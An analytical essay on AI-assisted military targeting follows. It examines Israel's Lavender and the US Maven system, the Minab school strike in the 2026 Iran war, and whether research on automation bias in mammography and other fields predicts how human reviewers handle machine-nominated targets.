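The military answered in a statement that appeared in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It disputes much of the officers' account:

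| | Officers' account (press report) | Israeli military (official statement) |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
| Status of the people in it | Reviewers treated a mark almost as an order | Not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack |
| What reviewers do | Confirm that the target is a man | Examine each target independently against legal definitions and military rules |
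| Error rate | About 10% in a sample | No figure |

Both accounts of the reviewers' work could be true, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did under pressure. A written rule that analysts must examine each target independently is no evidence that they had time to do so.

The accounts conflict about the software itself. The military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). A score from 1 to 100 would be such a prediction. A few days later, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot settle the dispute unless the military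 opens its systems to inspection.

### Maven from detection to approval

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. No single public account covers the whole path from detection to strike. The following order is an inference from several press reports:

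1. Algorithms search the incoming data for objects such as vehicles, and the map shows possible targets in coloured boxes.
2. An analyst or officer accepts or rejects each one.
3. The software ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, using Anthropic's Claude model, according to Air Force Times.
4. A commander approves the strike.
5. The system passes the decision to the unit that will fire.

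A building may enter this process without any detection at all, because the military already keeps databases of known sites.

Reports differ on how much the software proposes by itself. Air Force Times, citing *The Washington Post*, says it generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, gives the official position that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that commanders decide on every strike.

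The most specific figures on speed predate the war. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that an officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people in the same corps could match the output of the roughly 2,000 targeting staff used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

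Manson's article also contains a rare public comparison of accuracy. Soldiers in the corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% in snow. These figures describe software from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the version used in Iran. Because they measure the soldiers and Maven working separately, they also don't show how often a soldier rejects a wrong box, which is the skill that human approval depends on. Recognising a tank is also a different task from working out whether a building is still a barracks.

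### The pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor's (2026) *Newsweek* analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help and 13,000 within a month.

Many people can check targets in parallel, so a rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, is not the time anyone spent checking each one. For example, 125 analysts on eight-hour shifts could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a day. Much of the work may also have come earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for years and that the military added hundreds of locations to its lists in the weeks before the attack. Some of the intelligence that staff had to review for each target was years old.

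Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes would follow. He didn't say how much time they had, and there is no public figure for Maven in this war comparable to the Israeli officer's 20 seconds.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but The Yeshiva World reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

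The intended target was apparently an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base next door. The school had once been part of that base, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The chronology below rests entirely on press reports. The 2019 entry comes from the *Los Angeles Times* via The Decoder. The others come from CNN's unnamed sources and satellite images, which 袁 (2026) relayed for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*.

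| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | A satellite image shows the school and the base in one compound |
| 2016 | An image shows a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school |
| 2019 | An analyst records the change in a tool that has no link to the official target database |
| December 2025 | An image shows people apparently playing in the schoolyard |
| Before the attack | Two target databases carry warnings that records on Iranian targets need updating, but senior commanders proceed |
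| 28 February 2026 | A Tomahawk cruise missile hits the school |

The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times over the years but nobody updated the database. CNN's sources described some of the information as a decade old, while *The New York Times* put the age of the imagery at seven years. If the *Times* is right, the imagery dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence. A newer picture might then not have been enough, because the staff also had to notice what had changed and correct the record.

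CNN's sources attribute the commanders' decision to "expediency", according to Common Dreams. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats, and left the records of many less urgent targets unchanged. The commanders overrode a correct automated warning, much as readers of mammograms dismissed correct marks. But the warnings seem to have covered a large number of Iranian targets, so they would have shown the commanders that the list was unreliable without directing them to the school.

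### How much of the Minab error was due to AI

Officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that human error probably had. In September, however, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The investigators' findings remain unpublished and are known only from press reporting.

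These statements can be reconciled. Pentagon officials point out that Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases, so the software can work as designed and still process a wrong record. If the error began in a database, Palantir could be right about its software, and investigators could still be right that people relied too much on the output. This is an inference, and it doesn't establish whether Maven nominated the site, ranked it, or only helped the campaign move so fast that nobody rechecked the site.

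Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also made a 90% cut to the Defense Department teams that helped commanders confirm that targets were military sites, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) stressed after the strike. Someone who compared the 2016 image with the target record could have seen the problem, which suggests that verification was feasible in this case. Whether it was feasible for every target on the list depends on how many people the military assigned to the work and how soon it wanted to attack.

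### The military case for fused data and human approval

Militaries argue that such systems make strikes more discriminating. An analyst who sees satellite images, intercepted communications and lists of protected sites together can notice contradictions that would be missed in separate files. The Israeli military describes its database as a way to keep information on each operative up to date. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped commanders filter out irrelevant information and make better decisions faster than the enemy could react. In this view, a commander who must approve each strike adds judgement and remains accountable for the strike.

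Minab gives this argument some support. The facts that could have saved the school were already in American records or visible in satellite images, but the 2019 note was in a tool that didn't feed the target database. Software that compared the note with the database might have caught the mistake. Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven along these lines, according to The Yeshiva World. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened the rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

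Serious mistakes also happened before AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A fair test would compare how many civilians are harmed in strikes with and without the software, under similar conditions.

The weak point in the military case is how commanders use the time the software saves, since they could either check each target more thoroughly or strike more targets. RUSI's analyst accepts that AI could refine targeting but concludes that Israel used it in Gaza more for speed than accuracy, and Feldstein makes a similar criticism of the American campaign. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that past civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can produce such errors faster. He added that militaries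 rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. The changes to Maven after Minab are an exception, but no public results show how well they work or how often analysts act on the new warnings.

### What the public record leaves out

Neither the official statements nor the press accounts of Lavender and Maven give the share of nominations that reviewers reject. Even that number would not be enough. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 100:

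| | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Wrong targets among the 900 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who rejects at random | 10 | 90 | 90 (10%) |
| Reviewer who can often tell | 80 | 20 | 20 (2.2%) |

Both reviewers reject 10% of nominations, but only the second makes the strikes more accurate. To tell them apart, a military would have to report rejections separately for correct and incorrect nominations.

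The accounts also lack a measure of how accurate the same reviewers are without the machine. Manson's figure of 84% comes closest, but it is for soldiers identifying tanks, not analysts deciding whether a site is military or whether a man is a fighter. Abraham's sources describe slower and more thorough checks before the army adopted Lavender's lists, but give no error rate for them. Without one, nobody can say how many of the mistakes in Gaza the software added and how many would have happened under the old procedure anyway.

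Verified outcomes are the hardest to obtain. After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it damaged. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened. For Minab, the military finished the first two stages within a week but had not ordered the third by early July, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). One official told CNN that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command received that investigation's findings in April and restricted access to a handful of officers. Other sources thought the investigation's interviews could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's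 Reuters report, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

Minab received this much scrutiny because many children died in a building that outsiders could identify as a school. If an army kills one man at home because he was carrying someone else's phone, it may keep him listed as a militant and so count the strike as correct when it calculates its error rate.

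## Which clinical findings carry over to target review

There are no public figures for how often reviewers catch a wrong nomination, so people who write about military AI often borrow evidence from medicine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites the Cologne mammography experiment alongside accidents from the 2003 Iraq War. In those accidents, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system accepted its threat classifications and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The experiment and the accidents may both be examples of people trusting a machine too much, but radiologists and missile operators work under very different conditions, and some clinical findings depend on those conditions more than others.

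### The two jobs compared

| | Screening mammography | Target review |
|---|---|---|
| What the person examines | Every woman's images, flagged or not | Usually one nominated person, building or object |
| Base rate before the software filters | About 5 cancers per 1,000 women | Not public |
| Flags that prove right | About 1 in 500 CAD marks; at least 1 in 11 safety-net alerts in the German PRAIM study | About 9 in 10 in the Israeli military's reported check of Lavender; no figure for Maven |
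| Time per case | Medians of 16 to 99 seconds in PRAIM | 20 seconds in one Israeli officer's account; 45 seconds at the fastest rate reported for Maven |
| The person's evidence | The images the software analysed, often with earlier films and clinical history | Often the same records the software used |
| Feedback on outcomes | Biopsies and cancer registries, within weeks to years | Mostly the attacker's own assessments |
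| Deception | None | Opponents hide, move and use decoys |
| After a positive call | Further tests | More review in some accounts, then a strike |

The most important difference may be how often the flags are right. CAD users had to find the rare useful mark among thousands of false ones. If the 90% figure for Lavender is correct, its reviewers had to find one wrong nomination among nine right ones. Wolfe's experiments showed that people tend to miss a larger share of whatever they seldom find. This tendency, which leads mammogram readers to miss cancers, would lead target reviewers to miss the machine's errors.

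Choosing the answer that is usually right also has opposite results in the two jobs. A radiologist who dismissed every CAD mark on an area they had already passed over would almost always be right, while a reviewer who approved every Lavender nomination would be right about nine times out of ten. The same habit could therefore lead radiologists to ignore CAD and reviewers to defer to Lavender. This is an inference from the numbers, and no published study has tested it on reviewers.

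Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 30 seconds on an examination without a tag, not much longer than the 20 seconds reported for target review, and nobody takes their speed as proof of carelessness. But a mammogram shows most of what a radiologist needs to decide on a recall, whereas a reviewer cannot read through a man's phone records, contacts and movements in 20 seconds.

Researchers also disagree about whether Lavender's reviewers worked that fast. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds per target were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they argue that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. Jovchevski and colleagues take the early reports as given, but argue that if reviewers had no time to verify anything,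 the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system and not to automation bias. On that view, experiments with radiologists who had unlimited time would explain little about Lavender.

The evidence a reviewer has matters as much as the time they have. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that an operator under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, cannot reliably overrule it. Suppose software makes 100 wrong nominations. In 60 cases the cause is a false record that the reviewer also relies on, and in the other 40 the software has misread a good record. If the reviewer catches 10% of the mistakes caused by false records and 90% of the misreadings, 42 mistakes are caught and 58 are approved. Now suppose a new version of the software never misreads a record. It makes 40% fewer mistakes, but the reviewer catches only six of the remaining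 60, so 54 are still approved, four fewer than before.

Mammography has a similar problem, since readers and CAD tended to miss the same cancers. But a recalled woman then has an ultrasound or a biopsy, which can reveal a mistake that the mammogram can't. Accounts differ on whether target review has an equivalent. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, the Israeli military uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers. If so, accepting a nomination resembles recalling a woman for tests. The officers who spoke to Abraham described something closer to operating on her because CAD marked her mammogram.

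Deception has no clinical counterpart. Tumours don't adapt to detection software, but an armed group that learns what a targeting system looks for can change its habits or plant false signs. The system's error rate could then rise without the reviewers noticing. The closest clinical evidence is the London experiment, where the researchers' choice of films made the software fail far more often than readers expected.

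### Missing flags and missing warnings

In target review, one possible counterpart to a missing flag is a real target that the software never nominates. Analysts who rely on the software to find targets may overlook it, much as Taplin's radiologists recognised fewer unmarked cancers when they used CAD. The army then loses a chance to strike the target, which may go on to kill people on the army's own side. But because no strike follows, the omission does not directly endanger civilians near the target.

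The other counterpart is a civilian presence that no system warned of, which can lead to a strike on civilians. The clinical finding applies only if analysts have some chance of noticing the civilians without a warning, and if the system warns often enough for the absence of a warning to seem meaningful. The first condition held at the school in Minab, where satellite images showed the fence and the separate entrance. Nobody has reported whether an analyst in that case took the absence of a specific warning as reassurance.

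The second condition may hold more often in future, now that Maven can flag inconsistencies in a target's record. If analysts respond as radiologists did, these warnings will help them catch some mistakes but make them a little worse at noticing civilians the software has overlooked. The net effect depends on how many civilian sites get a warning. In mammography, the software had to mark about 59% of cancers to break even in the British trial and about 95% in Taplin's experiment. Those figures are too far apart to give a useful estimate even for another group of radiologists, let alone for Maven.

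Still, the loss on unflagged items seems the safest clinical finding about individual behaviour to carry over. It appeared in radiologists, students and online volunteers, and with several kinds of image. It does not depend on false flags being as common as they were with CAD. But it can't apply to civilians who don't appear in any of the analyst's material, such as a family asleep indoors, because the analyst couldn't have noticed them without the software either.

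### Dismissed marks and ignored cautions

Radiologists probably often dismissed correct CAD marks because false marks were extremely common. In PRAIM, where alerts were much rarer, radiologists accepted about half of them. If most nominations are right, there is little reason to expect reviewers to dismiss them wholesale.

The finding may apply better to warnings against attacking, such as the database warnings that commanders reportedly overrode before the Minab strike. A warning that covers a large part of a target list has much the same weakness as a CAD mark, because it seldom changes the right decision about any one target. In an older case, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

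Research on trust suggests why such cautions become less effective. Alberdi and colleagues review experiments in which people relied on a tool much less once they noticed its errors. In one of those experiments, people who learned why the tool made errors were more willing to trust it and follow its advice. A warning about a specific problem with a record, such as a new fence in a recent image, might therefore work better than a general notice that the data are old. But nobody has published a test of this with commanders.

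### Approving a wrong nomination

The experiments with deliberately wrong advice come closest to the central risk in target review. In the Cologne experiment, as in target review, a machine proposed an answer and a person had to accept or reject it. A target nomination is closer to a recommendation than a CAD mark is, and according to Jovchevski and colleagues, earlier research found more automation bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis.

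Most of this clinical evidence comes from simulations in which the answers affected no patient, and the evidence that experts accept false alarms is weak. Ordinary practice in other branches of medicine provides some further evidence that they do. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth it led to unnecessary drug treatment. These false positives occurred in real care, and the clinicians could have checked the tracings themselves.

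Other estimates vary widely. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist. The tasks and denominators differ, so averaging these percentages would be pointless. They show that wrong advice can mislead trained people in several professions, and that how often it does depends heavily on the situation.

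Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. More time per target would help with weak automation bias, but a reviewer who regards the software as the higher authority might use the extra time to explain the contrary evidence away.

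Two other effects might make wrong nominations harder to reject. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article that also draws on the mammography experiments, describes "selective adherence", in which people follow an algorithm more readily when its output fits a stereotype. If reviewers do this, they will be worst at catching mistakes about men who fit their stereotype of a militant. Sánchez also suggests that fluent, assured text from a language model may make people overconfident in its output, but found no study that had tested this directly. This effect could matter for Maven, which reportedly uses a language model to draft legal justifications for strikes.

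### How many mistakes survive the check

The effect of a human check depends on the share of wrong nominations the reviewer rejects and the share of correct ones the reviewer rejects. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. The rejection rates below are invented for illustration.

| | Stricter reviewer | More lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
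| Right nominations rejected | 90 of 900 (10%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Nominations approved | 830 | 935 |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 20 (2.4%) | 80 (8.6%) |

In general:

odds that an approved target is wrong = odds that a nomination is wrong × (share of wrong nominations approved ÷ share of right nominations approved)

The stricter reviewer approves 20% of the wrong nominations and 90% of the right ones, which lowers the odds of a mistake by a factor of 4.5. The more lenient reviewer lowers them by a factor of only about 1.2.

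The quality of the list matters just as much. If 30% of nominations were wrong instead of 10%, the stricter reviewer would approve 60 wrong targets among 690, or 8.7%, about the same as the lenient reviewer's result with the better list. So a commander who knows only that a capable person checks every nomination can't tell how many approved targets are wrong.

No clinical figure can replace the invented rates. Radiologists in the Texas study of CAD rejected more than 97% of the marks, while second readers in the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues let about half of the false alarms stand. Using the first figure in the formula would make human review look excellent, and using the second would make it look poor. Both figures depend on how often the flags were right and how easily a reader could check them, and target nominations differ in both respects. A military could measure its own rates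 by planting nominations it knows to be wrong, as Alberdi's group suggested doing with mammograms, provided it withdrew any that a reviewer approved.

Even a low error rate can mean many wrong strikes if the software increases the number of targets. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares people who identify 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If 10% are wrong in both cases, the lenient reviewer would approve eight wrong targets a year from the shorter list, and the stricter reviewer would approve about 365 from the longer one. Screening has no equivalent, because faster reading doesn't lead a programme to invite more women with healthy breasts.

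Shereshevsky is also concerned that software could lead to far more destruction, even if every nomination were correct, by removing a practical limit on attacks. The law of war permits an army to attack lawful military targets but doesn't require it to attack them all, and armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike every one. Mammography studies provide no evidence about this concern.

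### Test results and results in the field

CAD did well in the test sets behind its approval but brought no significant gain in sensitivity in the large American registry studies. AI screening software did improve detection in MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, so CAD's results do not mean that targeting software must also disappoint. Test results did not reliably predict either outcome, which is a good reason to measure people and software together in the field.

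Measuring the machine and its user separately isn't enough. Sorkin and Woods, cited by Alberdi and colleagues, showed mathematically in 1985 that tuning an alarm to perform best by itself does not always give the best results from the alarm and its user together. More recently, in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, radiologists Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess called for evaluating complete diagnostic systems, not algorithms alone.

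MASAI's researchers could find out which women had cancer. A military might reasonably cite their study as evidence that experts and AI can work well together, but it can't run an equivalent one if it doesn't learn whether the people it killed were combatants. It could still test its reviewers on old cases whose facts have since become clear, although that would have the problems of a test set.

### The argument for transfer

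People in many occupations make similar mistakes with imperfect decision aids, which is the best reason to expect them in target review too. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of people monitoring automated systems or using them to make decisions. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Kahn and colleagues take their definition of automation bias from a 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, which describes the same errors of omission and commission.

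Automation bias may affect reviewers even when they consider one target at a time. A review by Lyell and Coiera, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, found it in single tasks, including reading mammograms and heart tracings. Parasuraman and Manzey had earlier found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as in a cockpit, which supported the objection that these reviews applied mainly to people doing several things at once.

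Newer studies cover more occupations. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model biased physicians' diagnoses. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified an AI's recommendations.

Verification doesn't always work, however. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, some people make these errors even after opening the information that shows the computer is wrong, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Training people, exposing them to failures and prompting them to verify have done little to prevent the errors. The article also warns that more accurate automation makes people less able to notice when it fails, so a military couldn't assume that reviewers would catch the same share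 of mistakes after an upgrade.

Given this range, it would be surprising if military reviewers were immune, and governments seem to agree. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. But the reviews show only that the problem is widespread, not how often it occurs in target review. Their findings also differ on who is most at risk. Inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled in Cologne, whereas Mosier's team found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

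### The argument against transfer

Shereshevsky objects that legal and ethical writers have repeated the claim about reviewers rubber-stamping targets so often that it sounds like established fact. These writers tend to overlook algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs well, which some research finds in high-risk decisions. Three recent experiments with military personnel offer some support for this objection.

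Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross report the largest of them in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

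This is direct evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a person. It doesn't show that they can tell a wrong nomination from a right one. A reviewer who distrusts every nomination equally will approve fewer strikes, but the share of mistakes among those strikes will stay the same. The extra information may have helped participants judge the case, or it may only have persuaded them to approve it. Shereshevsky acknowledges that one study has clear limits.

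Kahn and colleagues measured how people respond to wrong advice. In 2025 they asked 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point to decide from three visible features whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds per image. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 young people in nine countries who had some university education and had done the same task in 2022.

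Cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9% of the easier trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem to be out of all the easier trials, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Both are well below the rate for the Milan radiologists, who gave up a correct opinion for a wrong suggestion in 34% of readings.

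The task probably explains much of that gap, since a cadet could settle the question by comparing the picture with a guide. It may also explain part of the difference between cadets and the public. In practice rounds the cadets got 77% right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and so had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the difference between the groups, but the experiment can't show that military training caused it.

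The cadets' apparent aversion to correct advice needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that they rejected it in 44% of trials. But the 516 trials behind this figure are about as many as one would get by counting every easier trial with AI advice:

236 cadets × 5 easier trials × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524

That total would include trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so most of the "rejections" were probably agreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their first answers.

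*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports the third experiment, in which 81 trainee officers in Australia watched short videos. The trainees controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot a person who might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some videos had labels like those an AI system would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor wrong labels made a significant difference to the trainees' decisions, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The trainees could see the person for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong.

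Together, these experiments are a good reason not to assume that soldiers will defer to AI as readily as the inexperienced radiologists in Cologne did. They are weaker evidence about how reviewers would behave in a war. In the American and Australian experiments, the answer was usually visible on the screen, but no picture shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. As far as is known, none of the three experiments tested people after weeks of nominations that were nearly always right, when they should be most tempted to stop checking.

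The mammography studies also tested individuals who were free to disagree with the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology. A reviewer under a policy like the one Abraham's sources described might distrust the software and still approve its nominations.
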